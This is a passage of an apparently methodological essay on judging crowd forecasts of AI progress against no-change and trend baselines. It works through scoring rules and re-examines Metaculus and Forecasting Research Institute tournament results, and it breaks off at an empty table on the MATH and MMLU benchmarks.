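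A better approach is to choose several baselines before looking at any outcomes. These might be no change, an undamped trend and a damped trend, with the window and transformation specified for each. The analyst then applies every baseline to every question and publishes all the results. If the crowd beats every baseline on average, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used. If it beats only some of them, readers can see which ones. The analyst should also name one main comparison in advance, such as the crowd against the median of the trend forecasts, to avoid the temptation to pick a favorable one when writing the summary.

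Most studies of AI forecasts look back at questions that have already resolved, so the researchers know roughly how fast AI has improved and cannot fully set that knowledge aside when choosing an extrapolation rule. They can take the rule from other fields, such as the work on technology costs, and avoid growth rates that nobody had published at the time. Using later growth rates is an especially easy mistake to make with training compute. Researchers can also explain why they chose the rule. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* includes a similar explanation in its guidelines for people who forecast epidemics.

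The scoring method and the rulings on disputed outcomes can introduce the same bias. Eli Lifland was responsible for both in the 2025 survey, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. This removed one conflict of interest, but fixing the scoring method before the outcomes are known is a stronger protection.

### A distribution from both sides

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A median forecast implies only one such probability, a 50% chance that the outcome will be higher. Over many questions, an analyst can test whether the crowd tends to forecast too high or too low by checking whether about half the outcomes were above the medians. Medians alone cannot show whether the crowd was too confident, because a crowd with an 80% interval of 58% to 62% and a crowd with one of 30% to 90% could both report a median of 60%.

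The 2025 survey's crowd forecast was the median of the respondents' medians, so it had no interval. On Cybench and the other numerical questions, only a minority of respondents added valid 80% intervals. The spread of the individual medians is a poor substitute because it measures disagreement between respondents. If they all answered 60%, the spread would be zero even if each of them was very unsure.

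The baseline also needs a distribution, because scoring a bare no-change forecast against a crowd's full distribution unfairly treats the baseline as completely certain. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams, avoided this with a baseline that repeats the latest value and takes its uncertainty from its own recent errors. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, the models improved on that baseline by about 20% at best, and by about 10% at the longest horizons.

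*Report the Floor* reaches a similar conclusion from 2,217 series in fields such as electricity, traffic and weather. It found that a no-change rule, which forecasts the last value with an interval based on past errors, was a far stronger competitor than its absence from most studies would suggest. The test covered only forecasts one step ahead, and few of the series grow like AI revenue, so the rule should do worse on AI questions. But leaving out its uncertainty would be a mistake, because that would weaken it further.

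### How the scores work

Absolute error is the distance between the forecast f and the outcome o, written |f − o|. A crowd that forecasts 60% when the outcome is 75% has an absolute error of 15 points. The measure is easy to understand and works well for benchmark scores given as percentages, which all run from 0 to 100.

For training compute, log error, |log f − log o|, is better because it depends only on the ratio between the forecast f and the outcome o. Using natural logarithms, forecasts of half and double the true value both have a log error of 0.69.

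Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year for three years, to 15.6 times its starting level. One forecaster expected it to double each year and predicted 8 times the starting level. Another expected it to grow 3.125-fold each year and predicted 30.5 times. Both were wrong about the yearly growth factor by a factor of 1.25, so both have a log error of 0.67. Their absolute errors are 7.6 and 14.9, which makes the forecaster who expected too much look twice as bad. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that for epidemics, which also grow exponentially, log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. Here that is 0.223 × 3, or 0.67.

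Absolute errors on compute are also hard to average. A 10% miss on a training run of 10²⁶ operations is a larger absolute error than a fivefold overestimate on a run of 10²⁴, so the biggest runs would dominate the average. Log error removes that problem but suits benchmark scores less well, because it treats a forecast of 4% when the outcome was 2% the same as a forecast of 80% when the outcome was 40%. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, the ranking of the models changed. The analyst should therefore specify the scale in a written plan before seeing the outcomes.

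Error relative to no change divides the crowd's error by the error of the no-change baseline:

|f − o| / |s − o|,

where s is the starting value. Below 1, the crowd wins. On SWE-Bench Verified the crowd forecast 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, a miss of 7.1 points. The record was 55% when the survey opened, and a no-change forecast from there misses by 25.9 points, so the crowd's relative error is 0.27. Later in December the record rose to 62%, which makes the relative error 0.38. With o3's 71.7% as the starting value it would be 0.77. Epoch AI gives that score as the record after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues rejected it because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Whether the crowd looks excellent or only slightly better than no change depends on that decision.

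This ratio becomes enormous when the quantity hardly moves. Suppose the crowd misses by 2 points on one question and 8 on another, while the no-change baseline misses by 1 and 40. The ratios are 2 and 0.2, which average 1.1, so the crowd appears to lose. Adding up the errors before dividing gives 10/41, or 0.24, and the crowd wins easily. Adding first is usually safer if the questions share a scale, but *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* concludes that every known measure can break down on some kinds of series.

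A skill score is one minus the ratio of the crowd's error to the baseline's error. Zero means the two errors are equal, and a negative score means the crowd's error was larger. For SWE-Bench Verified, the skill score is 73% when the baseline is the starting value of 55%, and 23% when the baseline is o3's score. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* uses the same formula to test a population model against a baseline that holds the latest birth rates constant. A skill score means little unless the reader knows the baseline, as the Metaculus analysis below shows.

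The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends absolute error to whole distributions. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to a result of x or less. After the outcome is known, the ideal curve is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at o. The score is the squared gap between the two curves, added up over all values of x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ o})² dx.

Suppose a forecast gives even chances to exactly 50% and exactly 70%, and the outcome is 60%. The forecast's curve differs from the ideal one by 0.5 between 50 and 70 and matches it everywhere else, so the score is 0.5² × 20, or 5 points. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS equals the absolute error, so analysts can compare a distribution with a point forecast.

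The log score is the logarithm of the probability density a forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. The score ignores the rest of the distribution, and a forecaster who gave the outcome almost no chance scores very badly. The table compares two bell-shaped forecasts with a median of 60%, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a wide one with 15.

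| | Absolute error | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 62% | 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Outcome 75% | 15 | 12.2 | 9.0 | −7.0 | −4.1 |

Both forecasts have the same absolute error. On both CRPS and the log score, the narrow forecast does better when the outcome is 62% and the wide one does better when it is 75%. The difference in the log score is much larger at 75%, because the wide forecast gave that outcome 18 times as much probability density. A no-change forecast of exactly 60% would have a CRPS of 15 if the outcome were 75%, and adding a reasonable amount of uncertainty would reduce its CRPS by 40%.

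Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they really believe. Bosse and colleagues note that differences in log score stay the same on any scale, so nobody has to choose between raw values and logarithms. But the log score is awkward for AI records, because a sensible no-change baseline gives some probability to the record staying exactly where it is, and probability concentrated on a single value has no finite density. Metaculus bases its scores on the log score and adds a small flat density to every forecast to prevent extreme results. CRPS is more practical for comparing crowds with no-change baselines.

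### Metaculus's 2023 track record

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its resolved AI questions and said that its forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines". It was responding to a claim that its record on yes-or-no questions was near chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's average Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the result) was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

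The numerical evidence comes from 88 continuous questions, on which 1,114 users made 13,683 predictions. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the CRPS. The community averaged 0.096 and the baseline 0.172, which is a skill score of about 44%. The baseline was weak, though, because it was uniform and so ignored the quantity's current value.

If the outcome is at position o in the range, the CRPS of a uniform forecast is [o³ + (1 − o)³]/3. Suppose a benchmark question runs from 0% to 100%, the current record is 25% and the outcome is 30%. The uniform forecast scores 0.123. A no-change forecast of exactly 25% scores 0.05, because it misses by 5% of the range, and its skill score against the uniform baseline is 59%. A crowd with a skill score of 44% on this question would have a CRPS of 0.069, which is better than the uniform forecast but worse than the no-change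 forecast, which requires only looking up the current record.

The result also depends on the range the question's author picks. Suppose a question about annual revenue has a range of zero to $100 billion, and revenue rises from $25 billion to $30 billion. The no-change forecast again has a skill score of 59%. With a range of zero to $200 billion, the same forecast would have a skill score of 88%.

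Metaculus's ranges do not seem to have been absurdly wide on the whole. If outcomes fall evenly across the range, a uniform forecast has an average CRPS of one-sixth, or 0.167, which is close to the 0.172 that Metaculus found. The figure would have been higher if outcomes had crowded near one end. But this score doesn't show how far the outcomes were from the values forecasters already knew, and Metaculus did not report that distance. If it averaged 9.6% of the range, a single-value forecast of no change would have matched the community. Some continuous questions also ask for a date, and these have no obvious no-change forecast.

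The analysis averaged each question's score over the time the question was open, so the community could benefit from new information while the uniform baseline stayed the same. A fair no-change baseline would also have to update whenever a new value appeared.

Comparing a crowd with a uniform forecast can make the crowd look too weak as well as too strong. Muehlbacher, who co-wrote the analysis, gave the example of predicting the sum of two dice. A perfect forecast would give the actual sum a higher probability than a uniform forecast does only two-thirds of the time, because less likely sums still come up. He also objected to comparing closing-time scores on AI questions with those on other questions, since many AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known.

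Metaculus resampled its 88 questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained the community's lead over the uniform baseline. This kind of test needs many separate questions, because a crowd that is only as good as a baseline will still beat it on five independent questions in a row about once in 32 tries. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because a single event, such as the release of o3, can push several benchmark scores in the same direction.

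## What happened when a tournament scored people against both baselines?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasts from 2022 against two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended a trend, whereas Metaculus used only a uniform baseline. The institute published the results in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual participants failed to beat either algorithm. The median of their forecasts did better and may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the trend.

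Only some of the questions concerned AI. Many were about rare events or quantities that change little in two years, and both algorithms predict these well.

### The tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts, typically from university departments, research labs and think tanks. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on short-run questions tended to hold particular beliefs about long-run risks.

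In the early stages of the four-stage process, participants forecast alone and then joined online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants spent months reading one another's reasoning, so their 169 final forecasts contain much less independent information than 169 forecasts made separately would.

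*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. In some cases, they also earned rewards for correctly predicting their peers' forecasts, which gave them a reason to think hard about 2100, a date too distant for them to collect a prize for accuracy. These incentives were stronger than those in the 2025 survey with the Cybench question.

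The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a fair baseline can use only information available by that date.

Participants debated 59 questions, but the institute counts 172, apparently because many of the 59 asked for separate answers for several years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress, such as spending on training runs.

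### The error measure and the two algorithms

The answers came in different units, so the raw errors can't be averaged. For example, the superforecasters' median for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, 40% below the actual cost of $7.50. Their median for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. The carbon capture forecast was proportionally much further off, but the raw errors are 3.00 for hydrogen and 0.31 for carbon capture, so a plain average would give the hydrogen question about ten times as much weight. If the hydrogen question had asked for the cost per tonne, it would get nearly 10,000 times as much.

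The institute used a standardized absolute forecast error. Standardizing usually means dividing each absolute error by the spread of errors on the same question, so the units cancel. If participants' errors on the price of hydrogen had a standard deviation of $1.50, a miss of $3.00 would count as 2, and the score would be the same if the question used the price per tonne instead of per kilogram. Small differences count heavily on questions where nearly everyone agrees, because the spread is small.

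The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. It equates a gap of 1.82 standard deviations with the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles of performance, as on a bell curve.

For an event that has not happened, the no-change algorithm forecasts that it still won't. The other algorithm, in the institute's words, "simply extrapolated the current trend". The summary has no formula for either one, so it is unclear how many past years the trend covered and whether the institute used a logarithm or a logit. These choices hardly matter for a slow series. If a quantity grows 1% a year, a straight line and an exponential curve give nearly the same forecast two years ahead. But on the invented benchmark, different trend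 rules gave one-year forecasts from 73% to an impossible 114%. The finding about the trend is therefore more reliable for slow-moving quantities than for AI.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

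Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the 38 questions could distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, and noisy scoring alone does not explain the failure to beat the algorithms. But part of the public's deficit may come from a narrow weakness, since people without forecasting practice often give far too much probability to rare events, and this set had many of those.

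The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If individual scores followed a bell curve, the median forecast would beat about five participants in six. The institute calls the evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm "weak but positive", so that algorithm probably ranks somewhere between the typical participant and the median forecast. The trend algorithm is harder to place, because the lack of evidence that the crowd beat it is compatible with a tie, a narrow win for the crowd or a clear loss.

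With 38 questions, an analyst could easily miss a real advantage. Suppose the analyst counts how often the crowd's forecast is closer to the outcome than the trend's. If the questions were independent, a crowd with no advantage would win 25 or more about 4% of the time, so 25 wins would be reasonable evidence of skill. But a crowd with a 60% chance of winning each question would reach 25 wins less than a third of the time. A test that uses the size of the errors can be more sensitive, but these questions are not fully independent.

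The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. This is not very surprising, because knowing that a rare event will probably not happen by 2024 takes different skills from judging what AI might do by 2100.

### Why rare events and slow series favour the algorithms

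The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about slow-moving variables whose trends persisted.

If an event doesn't happen, a rule that gave it no chance gets a perfect score, and everyone who gave it any chance does worse. If ten independent events each have a 2% chance, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, so the rule would usually beat a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities.

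Absolute error makes this worse if the institute applied it to stated probabilities in the same way as to quantities. If an event's true probability is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% is off by 2 points when the event doesn't happen and by 98 points when it does, for an average error of 3.9 points. The rule that assigns 0% is off by 100 points one time in 50, for an average of 2.0. Even over thousands of such questions, the forecaster would have almost twice the rule's error. Squared error ranks the forecaster ahead, but only slightly, at 0.0196 against 0.0200.

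Slow series cause less distortion, since a forecaster who expects little change can at least match the algorithm. But on the carbon capture and hydrogen questions, participants expected a technology to take off and it didn't. If carbon capture didn't shrink between 2022 and 2024, a no-change forecast would have been between zero and 0.01 million tonnes, so it would have missed by at most 0.01 million. The superforecasters' median missed by 0.31 million and the experts' by 0.59 million, at least 31 and 59 times as much. On hydrogen, a no-change forecast would have beaten the superforecasters if the starting cost was anywhere between $4.50 and $10.50.

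That is an error, and the algorithms avoided it. But people made the opposite error about AI.

### The AI questions

The institute singled out AI results on three benchmarks and in one competition. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The competition is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

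| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 times |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 times |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 times |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 times |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 times |

All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups expected slower progress on every item. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order in forecasts for the following years, with superforecasters furthest below the outcome and experts closer.

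How badly this reflects on the forecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same general advance in language models raised all the scores. If a single cause fully determined all four outcomes, the joint chance would be the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The actual joint chance for each group is somewhere between its two figures. The experts might have been reasonable and somewhat unlucky, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters.

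The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall. On both climate questions they expected more progress than the superforecasters did and had larger errors. Their median forecast for hydrogen was $3.50, which missed by $4.00, while the superforecasters missed by $3.00. Their error on carbon capture was nearly twice as large as the superforecasters'. The experts expected more from technology on all six of these questions. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI in 2022 and less accurate on green hydrogen. Six questions picked out as surprises can't establish this, but it would explain how the groups could differ so much on AI and still tie overall.

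### Would the algorithms have won on AI alone?

The institute's summary has one overall result for the algorithms across all 38 questions and no separate score for AI. The overall result is a poor guide to how the crowd did on AI, because the four items in the table make up only about a tenth of the set if each counts as one question. Suppose the crowd's error was half the no-change error on those four questions and 20% larger than the no-change error on the other 34. Its relative error would average 1.13, so the crowd would lose overall despite winning easily on AI.

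The published probabilities imply that both groups' central forecasts on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were almost certainly too low. If both groups expected at least some improvement on the 2022 records, their forecasts were still closer to the outcomes than a forecast of no change. Both groups therefore very probably beat the no-change baseline on these three benchmarks, in contrast to the participants' general result.

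When the crowd's forecast is too low, a higher trend forecast beats it as long as the trend doesn't overshoot the outcome by more than the crowd undershot it. If the outcome is 85% and the crowd median is 80%, the trend has to fall between 80% and 90%. If the crowd median is 70%, the range widens to between 70% and 100%, so any logit trend above the median wins, because a logit trend can't exceed 100%. A large underestimate therefore makes the crowd easy to beat. The superforecasters gave the MMLU result only a 7.2% chance, so a trend above their median would probably have won. But a benchmark with few past scores, or one whose record had not improved in the period before October 2022, could produce a trend even lower than the crowd's forecast.

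The Olympiad question has no ordinary trend baseline. AI had won no gold medal before 2025, so extending the trend gives the same forecast as assuming no change. If the algorithm assigns zero probability to gold by 2025, its squared error is 1. The superforecasters' error is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, so both groups did better than the algorithm, but their errors were still large. A more useful baseline would extrapolate AI scores on similar problems and convert them into a probability of winning a medal, but this would take much more judgment than extending a trend line.

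Anyone could settle most of this with the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public collection of the tournament's data and code. It contains the anonymized forecasts and their dates, the full question texts and the public's survey answers. The institute assembled it for its first report on the tournament, so an analyst would need to add the outcomes, the records as of 2022 and the earlier scores needed to calculate the trend. The dates would let the analyst restrict each baseline to information available when the forecast was made.

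The collection also allows a test of whole distributions. On some questions participants gave their 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles along with the median. For a forecast x at percentile level q and an outcome o, the quantile loss is

q(o − x) if o is at least x, and (1 − q)(x − o) if o is below x.

Twice the average loss over the five levels is a rough approximation of the CRPS. Take an invented benchmark with a record of 50% at the cut-off and an outcome of 88%:

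| | 5th | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th | Approximate CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 55% | 62% | 68% | 75% | 85% | 12.3 |
| Trend | 60% | 72% | 80% | 86% | 93% | 4.5 |
| No change, stated with certainty | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 38.0 |

The crowd's median alone misses by 20 points, but the width of its distribution lowers the score to 12.3. With the real percentiles, an analyst could see how much the superforecasters' uncertainty made up for their low medians. The data have small defects because the platform sometimes recorded one person's percentiles a few seconds apart, which in a handful of cases led the institute to exclude valid forecasts.

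The next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Over that time, a forecast of no change should become easier to beat on growing quantities, and errors in the growth rate will throw the trend lines off by more. Several questions have long official records to extrapolate, including the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which has no data series to extrapolate. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

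## Did crowds beat the baselines on benchmark scores and paper counts before 2024?

An earlier tournament had far more AI questions. In the winter of 2020–21, Metaculus asked its users to forecast AI benchmark scores, counts of research papers, hardware performance and economic indicators. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed, had commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes. We can use the public data to estimate how a no-change forecast would have done on many of these questions, and how a trend forecast would have done on some.

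### What the tournament's scores measured

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Metaculus's own weighted combination of the forecasts, taken when each question closed, had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. A uniform forecast would score zero. The crowd beat the uniform forecast on about 70% of the questions, so it had some skill, but less than was usual on Metaculus, despite the prizes. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than most or attracted less careful forecasting. Accuracy was about the same on questions due within a year as on those due in two, and it did not improve with the number of forecasters.

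Four questions account for half of the total score behind that average, according to Prieto's public spreadsheet. Two were about the video game Montezuma's Revenge and two were about language benchmarks, and on all four the record apparently never changed. Forecasters had put a lot of probability at the edge of the permitted range, next to the existing record, which earns a very high log score when the record stands. Without these four questions the average falls to 0.37, although two hardware questions with very poor scores also pull that figure down.

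A no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right on all four, while the crowd's median was sometimes far off. For February 2023, the crowd's median forecast for the Montezuma's Revenge score was about 1.48 million, about 34 times the actual score of 43,791. The forecast still got the fourth-best log score in the tournament because it had two peaks, one near the top of the range and one at the bottom, near the outcome.

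Prieto found no overall bias across all the questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Benchmark scores mostly improved faster than the crowd expected, while paper counts and measures of computing power mostly grew more slowly. By a count of the spreadsheet's entries, progress was faster than the crowd's median on 20 of the 32 benchmark questions, slower on 11 and equal on one. Progress was faster than the crowd's quartile for fast progress on 15 of the 32, compared with the eight expected from a well-calibrated crowd. Only two of the 17 paper counts exceeded the median, and nine fell below the lower quartile. Many of these questions concern the same benchmark or research field at different dates, so they amount to far fewer than 49 independent tests.

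### Eleven benchmark questions

The next table includes every question in the spreadsheet that is about a single benchmark in January 2022 or February 2023 and has a companion question about June 2021. The only exception is Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, because Prieto could not reconcile its recorded scores with the public leaderboard.

The companion questions, which closed in mid-February 2021, can be used to estimate the record that forecasters could look up. With only four months left, most forecasters expected little change, so the more cautious quartile of their forecast is a good estimate of the February record. The longer questions closed in mid-March and mid-April. Records cannot get worse, so the record by then was at best equal to the June outcome. The no-change forecast should therefore be between the February estimate and the June outcome.

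The last column gives the range of trend forecasts that would have been closer to the outcome than the crowd's forecast. WikiText-103 scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Benchmark and task | Date | No change | Crowd median | Outcome | Trend beats crowd if it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (finding objects in photos) | Jan 2022 | 57.3–58.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 58.9–67.7 |
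| ImageNet (classifying photos) | Jan 2022 | 86.5–86.8 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 86.9–89.7 |
| SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) | Jan 2022 | 90.7–90.9 | 91.05 | 90.94 | 90.83–91.05 |
| WikiText-103 (predicting text) | Jan 2022 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 13.9–15.7 |
| miniImageNet (learning from one example) | Jan 2022 | 82.9–84.8 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 83.7–85.9 |
| COCO | Feb 2023 | 57.3–58.7 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 63.5–67.3 |
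| PASCAL-Context (labelling parts of a scene) | Feb 2023 | 58.9–60.5 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 63.6–74.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Feb 2023 | 90.7–90.9 | 91.85 | 90.94 | under 91.85 |
| WikiText-103 | Feb 2023 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 13.9–15.7 |
| miniImageNet | Feb 2023 | 82.9–84.8 | 89.9 | 86.1 | under 89.9 |
| WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries) | Feb 2023 | 87.8 | 91.6 | 87.8 | under 91.6 |

The crowd beat the no-change forecast on six of the eleven questions, whichever end of the range is right. These were both COCO questions, both WikiText-103 questions, ImageNet and PASCAL-Context. It lost on SQuAD2.0, miniImageNet and WikiSQL for February 2023. The results of the other two questions depend on when the records rose that spring. Of these, the crowd probably won the miniImageNet question, because in March it still gave a 25% chance to a score below 82.95, which would make little sense if the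 record had already reached 84.8.

Nine of the questions use a 100-point scale, so their errors can be added up. The crowd's misses total 22.8 points. The no-change misses total 31.3 if the records were still at their February levels when the questions closed, and 22.5 if they had all reached their June levels by then. The crowd's error was therefore between 0.73 and 1.01 times the no-change error. The lower figure is more plausible, because the crowd's forecasts in March still started close to the February records. That would be a modest advantage, and it rests on only six benchmarks. Three of the February 2023 questions excluded models trained on extra data, so their starting records could be slightly lower than those used in the table.

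Several of the crowd's wins were narrow. On COCO for January 2022, the crowd forecast 58.86 and the outcome was 63.30, a miss of 4.4 points. A no-change forecast would have missed by 4.6 to 6.0 points, so the crowd had predicted only a small increase. On WikiText-103, the crowd expected perplexity to fall by less than 0.1, but it fell by 1.0.

Some of the recorded outcomes are doubtful. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021) covered the record as of 14 January 2022, but Metaculus settled it on 22 March, so the official score might include a result from after the January date. For a related question, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021), the page gives an outcome of 124.32, but Prieto's spreadsheet gives 125.77. The crowd's median in the spreadsheet was 126.96, so its error is more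 than twice as large if the page's figure is used.

### Would a trend line have done better?

On the benchmarks that kept improving, a trend line with a modest slope would have beaten the crowd. For COCO in January 2022, any projected gain between about 1.5 and 10 points over ten months would have been enough. Prieto saw no obvious jump during that period in a chart of past COCO records, which suggests that an ordinary trend line would have fallen in that range. On the June 2021 question about PASCAL-Context, Prieto judged that the new record would not have surprised anyone who looked at the trend over several years.

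The crowd's longer forecast for COCO also implied faster progress than its shorter one. For January 2022, it expected a gain of about 1.5 points in ten months. A month later, on the question about February 2023, it expected a gain of 6.2 points in 22 months, or about 2.8 points every ten months. Applying that rate to the January question would have given a forecast of 60.1 and reduced the miss from 4.4 points to 3.2. Forecasters on these questions stayed near the current record when the date was close and expected much more movement when it was far away. Expecting more movement over the longer period worked well on COCO, which kept rising, but badly on miniImageNet, where they expected a gain of seven points in 22 months and the actual gain was about three.

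A trend line drawn at the wrong time could also have missed badly on COCO. The record rose from about 57.3 in February 2021 to 63.3 in January 2022. Continuing that growth on the logit scale for another 13 months gives 69.9 for February 2023, which is 4.5 points too high. A no-change forecast made in January 2022 would have missed by 2.1 points. The crowd missed by 1.9 points, less than either rule, even though it made its forecast nine months earlier, before most of the rise.

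The crowd made the opposite error on SQuAD2.0, forecasting 91.85% for February 2023 when the score stayed at 90.94%. A separate question allows a cleaner test, because forecasters could revise their answers until the end of 2021. In Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2020), 26 forecasters had a median of 91.85% for the end of 2022, with a lower quartile of 91.22%. The record had been 90.94% since June 2021 at the latest, so they gave less than a one-in-four chance that it would stand for another year, which it did.

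The no-change forecast was exactly right on that question. The record had risen by about 0.2 points from February to December 2021, and extending that pace on the logit scale gives 91.2% for the end of 2022, an error about a quarter the size of the crowd's. Some of the 26 people may have forecast early and never updated, but anyone who checked the leaderboard in December would have seen that the score had hardly moved all year.

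These questions suggest that trend lines would have beaten the crowd on several benchmarks. The trends would have predicted more progress than the crowd expected on COCO and PASCAL-Context, and less on SQuAD2.0. The evidence is weak for the other benchmarks. For example, a line through the WikiText-103 records could be steep or flat depending on how far back it starts.

### Paper counts

The tournament also asked how many papers in various fields researchers would post on arXiv, a public site for scientific papers. The crowd usually forecast too much growth. For language processing, it expected 9,582 papers between mid-January 2021 and mid-January 2022, but the count was 8,066. Prieto wrote of this question that Metaculus "bet on exponential growth continuing" and that growth was surprisingly weak.

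For a yearly count, the no-change baseline repeats the previous year's total. The crowd's forecast for language processing was 1,516 papers too high, so the baseline would have been closer if the previous year's total was at least 6,550, which means the field grew by less than 23%. The table gives this break-even growth rate for each field with a one-year question. It also gives the growth over the following year, calculated by subtracting the one-year counts and forecasts from those for the two years to February 2023. These growth rates are approximate because the periods are misaligned by a month.

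| Field | Crowd median, 2021 | Outcome | No change wins if growth was below | Next year's growth: crowd | Next year's growth: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 19,667 | 17,249 | 16% | 27% | 15% |
| Language processing | 9,582 | 8,066 | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4,015 | 3,375 | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| Few-shot learning | 1,834 | 1,671 | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| AI safety and interpretability | 576 | 560 | 3% | 49% | 16% |

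The site's monthly listings give a rough idea of how fast language processing grew in 2021. The lists for April, June, August, October and November contain 3,680 papers for 2020 and 3,726 for 2021, a rise of 1%. October distorts the comparison because the autumn rush, which probably follows the conference calendar, seems to have come a month earlier in 2021. *Computation and Language* (2020) lists 1,278 papers for October and *Computation and Language* (2021) lists 880, while September 2021 had 1,111. Without October, the rise is 18%.

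Both figures are below the break-even rate of 23%, so a no-change forecast probably beat the crowd. They imply a 2020 total of roughly 6,800 to 8,000 papers, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 100 to 1,260. Computer science papers on the site grew by about 25% in 2020, and applying that rate to language processing gives a trend forecast between 8,500 and 10,000. The crowd's forecast is inside this range, as one would expect if its members were extrapolating past growth. The trend would have beaten both the crowd and the no-change forecast if the 2020 total was near 6,800, but would have been the worst of the three if it was near 8,000.

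For the other fields, the next year's growth is the best available guide. If growth in 2021 was similar, a no-change forecast beat the crowd on reinforcement learning and perhaps narrowly on computer vision, while the crowd won on few-shot learning and AI safety. The crowd's one-year error on AI safety was under 3%, which a no-change forecast could match only if the field had almost stopped growing. So the crowd did best on the small, fast-growing fields and worst on the large ones whose growth had slowed.

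Forecasters guessed too high even when part of the count was already available. Metaculus asked for the number of language papers from 14 December 2020 to 14 June 2021 and closed the question on 14 February, a third of the way through. The community's median forecast was 4,391, but the actual count was 3,938. Prieto warns that counts over such short periods may depend more on conference dates than on underlying growth, and the October figures support this.

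### MATH and MMLU

Scores jumped much more on newer language benchmarks. Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind opened in August 2021 with questions about four benchmarks. The table gives the crowd's forecasts for 30 June 2022 and the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Crowd's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
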